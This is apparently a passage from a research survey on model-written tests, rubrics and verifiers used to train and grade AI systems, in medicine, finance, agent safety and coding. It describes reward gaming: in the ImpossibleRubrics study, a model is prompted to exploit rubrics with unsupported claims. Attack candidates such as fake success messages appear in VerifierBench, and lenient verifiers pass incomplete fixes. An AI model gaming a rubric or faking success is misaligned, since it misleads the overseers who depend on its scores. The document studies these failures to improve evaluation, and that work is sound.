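A system can have the model write a reference solution and check that it passes the tests. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The system starts from an existing task and estimates how often the model in training succeeds at it. It then chooses whether to make the task harder, easier or just different, aiming for a success rate of about 50%. A model rewrites the instruction, data files, reference solution, tests and software environment together. The system keeps the new task only if the reference solution gets full marks on the new tests.

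Training on 100 such tasks raised Qwen 3.5 35B's score from 40.0% to 49.2% on one benchmark of command-line work and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. The other methods compared used the same check on the reference solution and raised the score on the first benchmark to between 43.2% and 46.8%. Because all the methods used this check, the experiment shows that choosing the difficulty of tasks helps, but not whether the check does.

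The check rules out tests that nothing can pass, as long as the solution doesn't cheat. But tests that accept everything would also satisfy it, because it only involves one solution that is supposed to be right. SWE-Universe's scripts must also fail on the broken code.

The check can also miss a mistake that the solution and the tests share. Suppose a model writes a task about finding the route with the lowest total through a grid of numbers. Its reference solution always steps to the smaller number, which doesn't always give the lowest total, and the model works out the expected answers in the same way. On a grid where the lowest total is 24, the solution returns 25 and the expected answer is also 25, so the system accepts the task. The test then fails an agent that finds 24 and passes one that makes the model's mistake.

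Misread instructions have the same effect. If a task involves a date written 03/04 and the model takes it to mean 4 March, both the solution and the tests will use 4 March, even if the files come from a country where it means 3 April. Running the solution against the tests won't reveal the mistake, because the two agree. Wu and colleagues say the check shows only that a task is internally consistent.

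Having a different model write the tests would help when the two models make different mistakes. But models often make the same mistakes, as Iyengar found when several of them judged the same mathematics answers.

An anchor from outside the model can catch a shared mistake. The systems differ greatly in how much of one they have:

| System | What the model wrote | Anchor that came from people |
|---|---|---|
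| HardTestGen | Inputs, the validity check and some comparison programs | Up to eight correct programs per problem |
| Chambon and colleagues | Programs that produce inputs | Verified correct programs, and wrong ones |
| SWE-Universe | The installation and test script, and sometimes new tests | The code before and after a real fix, and the programmers' tests |
| ReSyn | The puzzles, questions and verifiers | None for the verdicts; people chose some of the topics |
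| Verified web environments | The sites, tasks and conditions for success | None while building; people tried the finished tasks |
| Envs-FORGE | The new instruction, data, solution, tests and environment | None for the new version, which starts from an existing task |

The first three systems have an anchor because someone had already solved the same problem. This limits which tasks they can cover, even in programming contests, where solutions are plentiful. Only 68% of the problems that He and colleagues collected for HardTestGen came with a human solution, and they had to leave out the rest.

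## Rubrics written by models

Each PaperBench rubric took people tens of hours to write. A language model can write a rubric in minutes, but it is hard to tell whether the rubric is good. Running a correct program gives the expected outputs for a test suite, but there is no similar way to get the right criteria for a medical conversation. Researchers therefore usually compare a model's rubric with one that an expert wrote for the same question.

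### Asking a model for a rubric

The simplest method is to ask a model for a rubric in a single request. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) showed models a medical conversation and asked for a list of criteria for judging the next reply. Each criterion had to be a yes-or-no judgment, measure one thing, avoid overlap with the others and fit that conversation. Together, the criteria had to cover everything a physician would care about.

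A model that writes a rubric this way relies on its own knowledge. If it doesn't know that aspirin is dangerous for children, its rubric won't penalize an answer that recommends it for a child. A reference answer shows the model what a good answer contains, and in Gunjal and colleagues' training experiment, model-written rubrics worked better when they were based on one. But someone has to supply the reference answer, and the model may turn incidental details of that answer into requirements, much as the pylint test required a function name that one programmer happened to choose.

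Developers can also split the job into stages. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, did this for open-ended writing, where a request has no single right answer:

1. The model lists 15 to 20 qualities that a good response to the request might have.
2. It merges overlapping ones and keeps between five and eight.
3. For each one, it describes what a response must do to earn each range of scores.

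The second stage prevents double counting. If a rubric rewards both "clear structure" and "logical organization", a response gets credit twice for the same thing.

Zhao and colleagues trained one small writing model with these staged rubrics and another with rubrics written in a single request. The model trained with staged rubrics scored 0.097 higher on WritingBench, which is scored from 0 to 1. The gap was just as large before reinforcement learning began, so it didn't come from using the rubrics as rewards. The researchers also gave the writing model each rubric before it wrote, and used the rubrics to help choose the example texts it learned from. They set each rubric before training, while some other systems revise theirs during training.

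### Comparing a model's rubric with an expert's

One test measures how much the expert's list of criteria overlaps with the model's. A language model rates the similarity of each pair of criteria from 0 to 9, and each criterion's score is its highest rating against the other list. The average for the expert's criteria shows how much of the expert's rubric the model covered, and the average for the model's criteria shows how much of the model's rubric matches the expert's. An F1 score combines the two averages.

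The result depends heavily on what counts as similar. Skalnes and colleagues got F1 scores of about 0.5 for three rubric writers with the usual instructions, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. Similar criteria can accept different answers. For example, an answer with a dangerous dose can meet "states the dose of acetaminophen" but not "states the right dose of acetaminophen for a patient who weighs 50 kg".

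Another test scores the same answers with both rubrics and measures how well the scores correlate. The criteria don't have to match, but the result depends on which answers the researchers choose. If the answers come from eight models, some much better than others, the best model will probably do well on any sensible rubric and the worst will do badly, so two rubrics with different criteria could rank the models alike. The correlation wouldn't show what happens when someone improves an answer to satisfy one of the rubrics.

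Skalnes and colleagues therefore propose a third test, which they call interventional transfer. A model edits an answer, changing as little as possible, so that it meets every criterion in one rubric. A judge model then scores the original and the edited answer on the other rubric. The researchers also do the reverse, editing the answer so that it fails every criterion. If the other rubric has *n* criteria, and the answer meets *b* of them before the edit and *a* afterwards, then

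gain from an improving edit = (*a* − *b*) / (*n* − *b*),

loss from a worsening edit = (*b* − *a*) / *b*.

The gain is the share of unmet criteria that the edit fixed, after subtracting any it broke. The loss is the share of met criteria that it broke, after subtracting any it fixed. The researchers total the criteria across all questions before dividing.

Suppose an answer meets six of the ten criteria in a physician's rubric. Someone edits the answer to satisfy a model's rubric, and it now meets seven of the physician's criteria. The gain is one out of the four criteria that were unmet, or 25%. If an edit that fails the model's rubric leaves only two of the physician's criteria met, the loss is four out of the six that were met, or 67%.

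### Medical rubrics detect decline better than improvement

Skalnes and colleagues ran this test in October 2026 on 105 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the answers and made the edits. Three other models wrote rubrics: the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, the larger open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

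| The edit makes the answer | Rubric used for scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every criterion in the model's rubric | Physicians' | Gain of 11% for Opus 5, about 5% for DeepSeek and none for Qwen |
| Meet every criterion in the physicians' rubric | Model's | Clear gain only for Qwen |
| Fail every criterion in the model's rubric | Physicians' | Loss of 55% to 70% |
| Fail every criterion in the physicians' rubric | Model's | Loss of 40% to 65% |

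In the first row, only Opus 5's result was clearly above zero. Even when an answer scored perfectly on Opus 5's rubric, it still failed nearly 90% of the physicians' criteria that it had failed before. But answers that failed a model's rubric also lost most of their credit on the physicians' criteria.

One possible explanation is that a strong model's answer already meets the obvious criteria, which both physicians and models tend to list. The unmet criteria are more unusual, so the two rubrics share fewer of them. The overlap ratings support this. Model-written criteria that the original answer met had an average similarity of about 4.5 to the closest physician-written criterion, compared with 3.5 for those it did not meet.

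The worsening edits were also more drastic, cutting answers to between 42% and 62% of their original length, and deleting half of an answer will hurt its score on almost any rubric. But the pattern was similar when the researchers edited for one criterion at a time, which left answers at 92% of their length. Edits that made an answer meet a model-written criterion it had failed improved no physician's criterion in 82% to 87% of cases. Edits that made an answer fail a model-written criterion it had met worsened no physician's criterion in 47% to 57% of cases.

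These results support using model-written rubrics to monitor a system. If a hospital changes its chatbot's instructions and the score on a model-written rubric falls sharply, the answers have probably also become worse by physicians' standards. A drop on a single criterion is much weaker evidence, because about half of those drops corresponded to nothing in the physicians' rubric.

The results are discouraging for training, because a model could learn to satisfy the generated rubric without improving much by the physicians' standards. However, Gunjal and colleagues raised scores on physicians' rubrics by training a small, older model on generated ones. That model probably still failed many obvious criteria, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra failed fewer. If that explains the difference, generated rubrics would help weak models catch up but do less for strong ones. Neither study tested this directly.

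The physicians' rubrics are also an imperfect standard. Farrow and colleagues found that the rubrics often miss serious clinical errors, so an edit could improve an answer without raising its score. Skalnes and colleagues had no second set of physicians' rubrics for the same questions, so it is hard to know whether 11% is low. One physician's rubric might not transfer well to another's either.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

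In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model tries to get the highest score it can, honestly or not, whereas the edits in the previous study were not attempts to cheat. They wrote 169 questions that call for a definite answer and paired each with a small set of documents that doesn't support one. An honest answer has to explain what the documents leave open.

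One question asks for a single percentage as the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents quote a 2022 review that found no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 15 points for stating one percentage, 15 for avoiding cautious language, and 20 for answering 0.0% on prevention, because no trial existed. But a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug never works. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 points, while an honest answer that no probability could be estimated scored 36. The judge model applied the rubric as written, so the fault was in the criteria.

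Each test has four steps:

1. A model reads the question and documents and writes a rubric. Nothing tells it that the question has no supported answer.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score that answer and an honest one that the researchers prepared in advance.
4. A checker, again Opus 5, compares the designed answer with a list of claims that the documents do and don't support.

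The rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer makes an unsupported claim and scores at least as high as the honest one. Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 of the questions, which they had not selected for difficulty:

| Rubric writer | Rubrics exploited |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-luna | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% |
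| GPT-5.5 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% |

Stronger models generally wrote safer rubrics, though the small differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The kind of question mattered more than the model's strength. For three Claude models, the rate was 52% to 60% when the documents held too little evidence, and zero when the documents plainly contradicted the question's premise.

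The researchers picked 45 questions because earlier rubrics had failed on them. The eleven models' rubrics failed on 36% to 98% of these questions. A crude rubric that rewarded only decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging failed on 64%, and the rubrics from seven of the models failed at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that a cheating model can learn from specific criteria exactly which unsupported claim to make.

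A general reminder to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. With it, the rate on the 45 hard questions fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was larger than chance would easily explain, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons.

All of these rates depend on the checker in the fourth step. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics by Opus 5, with answers that GPT-5.5 had designed to exploit them, and changed only the checker. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two checkers reported every violation that Opus 5 did, and many more. If they were right, the rates in the table could be far too low, since Opus 5 was the checker there too. One of the researchers had labelled 40 answers by hand and agreed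 with Opus 5 on 38, but these were different answers, so the labels don't show which checker was right.

Rubrics did better when no model was trying to exploit them. In a smaller experiment on 18 of the hard questions, Sonnet wrote five answers to each without seeing the rubric, and a rubric written by Opus was used to pick the best. For 13 questions, at least one answer was honest, and the chosen answer was honest every time. For the other five, every answer made an unsupported claim. Overall, 28% of the chosen answers made an unsupported claim, compared with 44% expected from choosing at random. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between the two experiments, because the model may never see the rubric but training reinforces whatever scores well.

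### Finance rubrics that look up the answers

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. Its system, built for financial research, does far more than ask a model for criteria. A typical question in this field is how large a company's debt is relative to its earnings. A useful criterion has to include the right figure, which changes with each new filing.

Experts first wrote general guidance on what counts as evidence, how to do calculations and how to divide the points. Models used this guidance to draft reusable criteria for 200 kinds of task, and the experts screened the criteria. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol searches the web, runs calculations and writes a rubric with the expected figures. Claude Opus 5 then reopens every source and recalculates every value. Fixed rules in code reject a rubric if, for instance, more of its points go to intermediate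 steps than to the results the question asked for. If a rubric still fails, the system refers it to a person.

Lee and colleagues tested the generated rubrics on three finance benchmarks whose rubrics experts had written or reviewed. Eight models answered each question, and the researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how the two rubrics ranked the answers. Without ties, tau is 1 if the rubrics put every pair of answers in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs, so a tau of 0.616 means that they agree on about 81%. The table compares FinAutoRubric with a single request to the same model. "Values covered" is the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric matched, including the expected figure or fact.

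| Benchmark | Tau, single request | Tau, FinAutoRubric | Values covered, single request | Values covered, FinAutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 0.488 | 0.616 | 32.5% | 60.8% |
| FrontierFinance | 0.494 | 0.510 | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.579 | 0.678 | 46.4% | 80.8% |

FinAutoRubric covered many more of the experts' values, but its advantage in ranking answers was clearly larger than chance only on the first benchmark. Its scores still differed from the experts' by about 20 points out of 100 on average.

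The comparison also showed that overlap can be misleading when it ignores the values. When values were ignored, a method called Qworld covered 92% of the experts' criteria on BigFinanceBench, more than FinAutoRubric's 78%. With values included, Qworld covered 24%, and it agreed least with the experts' rankings on all three benchmarks.

Three in-house analysts then compared the two rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which. They preferred to grade with FinAutoRubric's rubric in 107 of their 135 judgments and with the expert's in 21, and the other seven were ties. Some expert rubrics gave points for facts that the question hadn't asked for, and three contained wrong figures or statements. The analysts disagreed about style. One wanted credit for every step of a calculation, while another wanted most points on the final result.

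In a small additional test, experts graded the answers themselves, and FinAutoRubric put 22 of 26 pairs in the same order as the experts. This is some direct evidence that its rubrics grade correctly, which a preference for them doesn't prove. Lee and colleagues did not test the rubrics as rewards for training.

### Rubrics for agent safety

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used model-written rubrics for training. GPT-5.1 wrote both the rubrics and the tasks, which test whether an AI agent uses tools safely, for example when a user asks it to clear unnecessary files from a phone. Most of the criteria are simple checks that a program can make, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool.

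To test the rubrics, the researchers had people correct GPT-5.1's criteria for a sample of 200 tasks. They then scored eight attempts at each task with both the original and the corrected rubrics, on a scale from about −1 to 1. A task's average score differed by 0.115 between the two rubrics, weighted across harmless, sensitive and harmful tasks. The corrected rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that GPT-5.1's errors were mostly false acceptances.

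This comparison favours GPT-5.1, because people started from its criteria and may not have noticed what was missing. But rubrics that Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 wrote independently came almost as close to the corrected ones, with differences of 0.127 and 0.136. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks five times, the versions differed by 0.120 on average, so human correction changed the scores about as much as asking the model again.

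Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the rubrics cut its average rate of unsafe behaviour on four separate benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. Its score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. A simpler reward based on fixed rules reduced unsafe behaviour only to 24.2%. Loye and colleagues didn't train a model on the corrected rubrics, so the effect of the remaining errors on training is unknown.

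### What each rubric writer had to work with

The studies measure different things, so their figures don't form a ranking. They also gave the rubric writers very different amounts of help:

| Study | Domain | What the rubric writer received | Guidance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalnes and colleagues | Medical conversations | The conversation | General instructions on form |
| Qin and colleagues | Questions that the documents can't settle | The question and documents | None in the main test |
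| Lee and colleagues | Financial research | The question, web search, calculation tools and a bank of criteria | Experts' guidance, coded rules, and a person when the system fails |
| Loye and colleagues | Safe use of tools | The task, its type of risk and notes on how to judge it | Templates for criteria and four fixed areas to cover |

The rubric writers with more guidance did better, but they also had easier material. A model can look up a company's debt in a filing, and a program can check whether an agent deleted a file. In RUBAS, the rubric writer also knew whether a task was harmful. The writers in the medical study, however, had to decide for themselves what a good reply should contain, and those in ImpossibleRubrics had to notice that the evidence couldn't support what the question called for.

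Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on which kind of help matters, because they removed parts of their system one at a time. The share of expert values covered on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8% to 56.0% without the bank of criteria, and to 41.9% without the reviews. Checking the figures mattered more than having a ready-made list of things to check. But checking is slow, and the models can spend up to 110 minutes on the rubric for one question. The same method would help less with medical conversations, where many criteria, such as whether to ask about allergies, have no figure to look up.

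## Verifiers written from the task description alone

FinAutoRubric could look up the figures it needed, and SWE-Universe could try its scripts on a project before and after a known fix, but a new task often has neither figures to look up nor a known fix. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write a working verifier from only the instruction and the software environment, which is all that someone attempting the task would have.

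### How the benchmark works

The agent has 90 minutes to write a program that returns pass or fail. It also receives a note on the form candidates will take, and it can test its program on candidates it makes up. It never sees the official solution or the official verifier. The researchers then run the finished program on hidden candidates whose correct verdicts they know.

The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks and fall into three types:

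- **Tool calls (95 tasks):** an agent must call the right functions with the right values, for example to cancel five bookings.
- **State (80 tasks):** an agent must leave an app or a company's database in the right condition, for example after a customer asks to exchange a product.
- **Code (47 tasks):** an agent must fix a bug from SWE-bench Verified.

Of the 4,993 hidden candidates, 1,566 are right. The right ones are the official solution to each task and 1,344 variants, most of which differ only in presentation. The 3,427 wrong candidates are 2,629 ordinary mistakes, such as a missing step, and 798 attacks, such as a fake success message.

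The score combines the two rates, in percent, with every task counting equally:

score = TPR + TNR − 100.

A verifier that passes 6 of 9 right candidates and fails 7 of 8 wrong ones scores 66.7 + 87.5 − 100, or 54.2. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that passes everything or fails everything scores 0. A crash counts as a wrong verdict, so a program that never runs scores −100.

### Scores by model and task type

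The researchers tested 19 models in the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands). The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Score | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 52.9 | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.8 | 65.5% | 79.2% |
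| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.7 | 52.4% | 83.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 10.6 | 21.1% | 89.5% |

Every model's verifiers were better at failing wrong candidates than at passing correct ones. Across all 19 models, the true positive rate (the share of correct candidates passed) ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and the true negative rate (the share of wrong candidates failed) ranged from 79.2% to 96.3%.

The type of task made a large difference:

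| Task type | Average TPR | Average TNR | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6-sol) |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

A likely reason is that a tool-call request usually names the bookings and values involved, so the agent writing the verifier can take most of what to check directly from the request. For a state task, it has to work out what the database should contain afterwards, and the agent doing the task may reach that state in several ways.

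Yin and colleagues also tried 17 other combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the best result overall, at 66.2. Every model tested in OpenAI's Codex scored lower there, and GPT-5.6-sol's score fell by 26.6 points. The harnesses also used different reasoning settings, so it is unclear what caused these differences.

A verifier that resists attacks may still be useless. On state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers passed none of the attacks but only 23% of the correct candidates.

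### Verifiers that reject everything

Yin and colleagues analysed individual verdicts for nine models and found that between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every candidate for their task, correct or not.

In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote verifiers for all 222 tasks four times, in two harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort. Each time, between 123 and 135 of the verifiers passed every right candidate, and between 69 and 76 passed none. All but one of the verifiers that passed no right candidates also failed every wrong one.

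A verifier that rejects everything has a TNR of 100% on its task, which raises the average TNR. In one of the four runs, the average TPR was 64.0% and the average TNR was 95.0%, but 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. The other 147 therefore had an average TPR of about 97% and an average TNR of about 92%. Those 147 were slightly too lenient, and the low overall TPR came almost entirely from the 75 that rejected everything.

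Anyone who has a correct solution can easily detect this failure, because the verifier will reject it. This is one benefit of the real fixes that SWE-Universe used to check its scripts. Without a correct solution, a verifier that rejects everything looks the same as a good verifier for a task nobody has solved yet.

### The forgotten query

In one of the banking tasks, a sensible idea produced such a verifier. The customer-service agent had to submit a credit card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. The agent could use any tool on a public list, including one that looks up the customer's past disputes without changing the bank's records.

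GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a verifier with its own list of permitted tools, so that the verifier could catch an agent making unrelated changes. GPT-6 Astra left out the dispute query, which all nine correct candidates used. The verifier therefore rejected all nine for an "unsupported mutation", meaning a change the task didn't allow. It didn't replay any of them in the bank's software.

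Other verifiers failed because of similarly small omissions. One had to find an order containing three office items, and it recognised office items from a list of words. The list included "headset" but not "headphones", so the verifier counted only two office items in the order it was supposed to find and rejected all nine correct candidates.

### Why the agents' own tests missed these mistakes

Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra and the records of how it wrote them. For eight of the verifiers, including the banking one, the model never saw a correct solution pass. In the banking task, the model had used up its 20 allowed runs of the bank's software, so its test couldn't finish, which it acknowledged in its final message. Its test solution also left out the dispute query, so a completed test would have missed the mistake anyway.

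The other eight verifiers passed their tests, but only because the test solutions shared their mistaken assumptions. In a task from Django, the agent's verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named "\_\_init\_\_.py", to stop candidates from tampering with the tests. Django also uses that name for ordinary code. The agent's own test patch changed a different file and passed, but all four hidden correct patches changed an "\_\_init\_\_.py" file and failed.

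GPT-6 Astra also wrote a verifier for this task in Claude Code. That verifier protected the test files without banning the file name, and it gave the correct verdict on all 14 hidden candidates. The difference came from leaving out the unnecessary ban, not from broader testing, since both agents' test patches had changed the same file.

Testing more wrong solutions wouldn't have exposed the rule either. A wrong patch should fail, so its failure doesn't show whether the verifier rejected it for a good reason. To find an unnecessary rule, the agent has to change a correct solution in a way the task allows and check that it still passes.

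Yin and colleagues chose these 16 verifiers to explain particular failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

### Why more reasoning barely helped

Switching GPT-6 Astra from low to high reasoning effort raised its score by 0.5 points in one harness and lowered it by 1.3 points in the other. In both harnesses, scores rose on code tasks and fell on state tasks.

With more effort, the agent ran the task's software more often, and those runs counted toward the same 20-run limit as its tests. It exceeded the limit on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks in one harness, up from 4, and on 98 in the other, up from 21. In the first harness, it exceeded the limit before writing any verifier on 30 of 32 customer-service tasks, up from 0. This may explain the lower scores on state tasks, but the researchers didn't test whether a higher limit would have raised them.

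A single well-chosen run can make a verifier much more accurate. In a task about exchanging earbuds, Claude Opus 4.8 made the correct exchange in the shop's software and recorded the resulting state of the database. Its verifier compared candidates with that record and judged all 17 correctly. In another harness, the same model wrote out the steps of the exchange but never completed them successfully, and its verifier rejected all nine correct candidates.

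### Instructions for writing verifiers

*Veritas*, a later paper that shares authors with VerifierBench, tests whether better instructions help. It tells the agent what evidence the verifier will receive, and provides nine general principles and a searchable library of rules for fields such as banking. One principle is that each check should be as loose as possible while still separating right candidates from wrong ones.

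The paper measures agreement with official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts a missing verdict as an error. With the model GLM-5.2, the additions raised kappa from 0.563 to 0.787 on customer-service tasks. With only the nine principles removed, kappa fell to 0.250, well below the original 0.563, because the agent added more checks and rejected more correct candidates. The exact figures are uncertain because two runs of the same setup can differ by 0.08, but the drop to 0.250 is much larger than that.

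The researchers had used these customer-service tasks to develop the system. On 33 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that they hadn't used, kappa rose from 0.336 to 0.465. Even then, the verifiers passed only 45% of the reference solutions, although they rejected 97% of candidates that did nothing.

### Checking the official verifiers

A generated verifier can disagree with an official one because the official one is wrong. Yin and colleagues therefore put the official verifiers and their own candidates through six checks:

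1. **Replay:** the official verdict on each candidate must match the label the researchers gave the candidate when they made it. They settled disagreements by rereading the task.
2. **Repeatability:** running the verifier again from the same starting point must give the same verdict.
3. **Provenance:** each recorded verdict must be traceable to the exact candidate and version of the verifier.
4. **Consistent labels:** candidates that look identical to the verifier can't have opposite labels.
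5. **Trivial verifiers:** the candidates must expose a verifier that passes everything, one that fails everything, and one that passes only the official solution.
6. **Mutation testing:** when the researchers remove or change one check in the official verifier, the verdict on at least one candidate must change.

Suppose an official verifier checks the date and the price of a booking. If removing the price check changes no verdicts, the candidates don't include a booking with the right date and the wrong price, so the benchmark can't detect a generated verifier that ignores prices. The researchers made 1,410 such changes across the 222 tasks they kept, and every change altered the verdict on at least one candidate.

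The study started with 267 tasks and excluded 45 because of defects in the original benchmarks. It dropped all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. It also dropped five tool-call tasks whose answer keys contradicted the stated rules about default values. The other three were SWE-bench tasks in which the software misread test results and gave full marks to an empty report, so a candidate that did nothing could pass.

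The six checks can't catch every mistake. If the researchers misread a task in the same way as the people who wrote its official verifier, the labels and the verdicts will agree.

*Veritas* found that official verifiers tend to be too lenient. It tested 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten checks, by removing one section of the reference fix at a time. On 36 tasks, at least one incomplete fix still got full marks. In another benchmark, a verifier for a data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". When an official verifier has gaps like these, a stricter generated verifier can lose points for correctly rejecting a flawed solution.

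### How far to trust the VerifierBench scores

The correct candidates for a task are often close copies of each other. In the Django task, the four correct patches are the official fix and three superficial variants of it, so a rule that rejects one rejects them all. The verifier for that task counted as rejecting everything, even though it had passed the agent's own patch, which changed a different file. The all-or-nothing pattern therefore comes partly from how the researchers built the candidates, and some of these verifiers might pass a different kind of correct solution.

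In the main comparison, each combination of model and harness wrote only one set of verifiers, and the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain the differences in scores. Models with similar scores could easily rank in a different order in another run.

### Writing checkers for security flaws

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more information. Each of the 300 tasks is to write a static-analysis checker, a program that searches source code for a kind of mistake without running the code. The tasks come from real security flaws in 167 open-source projects. The agent has 50 minutes, sees the code before and after the flaw was fixed, and can run its checker on both versions.

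To succeed, the checker must give a relevant warning on the flawed code, stop giving it on the fixed code, and produce few false alarms on a more recent version of the project. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, assesses the false alarms, whether the checker captures the cause of the flaw, and how carefully the agent worked. Its verdicts agreed well with human ones (kappa = 0.85).

| Stage | Average over 21 combinations of model and harness |
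|---|---|
| The checker compiles | 78.25% |
| It separates the flawed code from the fixed code | 73.65% |
| It meets every requirement | 32.30% |

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenCode, succeeded on 45.33% of tasks. A checker can tell two versions of a program apart by looking for a detail of one particular fix, as some of SWE-Universe's scripts did, so telling them apart doesn't show that it will find the same kind of flaw elsewhere. But some of the large drop in the last row comes from how the agent worked and whether it finished normally, rather than from the finished checker. Ignoring those two criteria would raise the success rate in one DeepSeek V4 Pro run from 39.67% to 48.67%.

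Running the checker during development seems to help a great deal. When He and colleagues hid the results of those runs from DeepSeek V4 Pro, its success rate fell from 39.67% to 13.33%. Without a library of instructions and example checkers, it fell to 8.33%. The full run took place earlier under somewhat different conditions, so these changes may not explain the whole drop.

### What one right solution adds

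In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single known solution helps. They had models write test suites for short functions from a description, in one attempt and without reasoning first. The suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, though the same models were fairly good at judging individual programs.

The researchers then ran each suite on one program known to be correct and discarded the suites that rejected it. Among the remaining suites, the false rejection rate was 5% or less, down from 58% to 92%. But only 5% to 39% of the suites remained, depending on the model that wrote them. For the weakest model, 43% of the remaining suites tested nothing useful, because this check can't detect a suite that accepts every program.

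The known program can also repair test suites. Chen and colleagues ran it on each test input and replaced any wrong expected output with the one it produced. This gave 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites, which still caught at least 94% of wrong programs. The models had chosen good inputs but predicted the wrong outputs. HardTestGen avoids this problem by taking its expected outputs from human-written programs.

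### Learning checks from labelled answers

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with a collection of answers already labelled right or wrong. Their system looks for a small set of Python functions, each of which checks one property of an answer. In the simplest case, an answer must pass every check in the set. The search works as follows:

1. A model reads some labelled answers and writes several sets of checks.
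2. The system runs each set on the labelled answers and chooses one to improve.
3. A model sees examples of the set's false acceptances and false rejections and explains what went wrong.
4. The model uses this explanation to write up to three revised sets, and the system returns to the second step.

To choose a set in the second step, the system uses the formula

rating = F1 + *α* × exploration − *β* × number of checks + *γ* × feasibility.

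The exploration term favours sets that the system has rarely tried to improve. Feasibility is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the right answers and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise, so a set that rejects everything scores 0. The researchers tune *α*, *β* and *γ* for each task. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the highest F1, which has between one and six checks.

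The table shows F1 scores for checks written by GPT-5.4. The system used answers from GPT-4.1 in its search, and the researchers then applied the same checks to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1's answers, first draft | GPT-4.1's answers, after search | Gemini's answers, first draft | Gemini's answers, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 74.8 |
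| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 43.9 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (tool calls) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 25.1 | 37.1 |

Some of the first drafts probably rejected every answer. Three of the five models that wrote checks started with a score of 38.8. If these are macro F1 scores, as in HealthBench, a verifier that rejects every answer would also score 38.8, because GPT-4.1 got 36.7% of the AIME problems right.

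The gains after the search were uneven. On programming, Claude Haiku 4.5's checks didn't improve. GPT-5.4's checks gained 55 points on tool calls, but that gain disappeared on Gemini's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks for the same benchmark still gained 50.6 points on those answers. The first set of gains is probably too high, because it was measured on the same labelled answers that guided the search. The Gemini answers are a better test, but they are for the same problems, so they don't show how well the checks would work on new problems.

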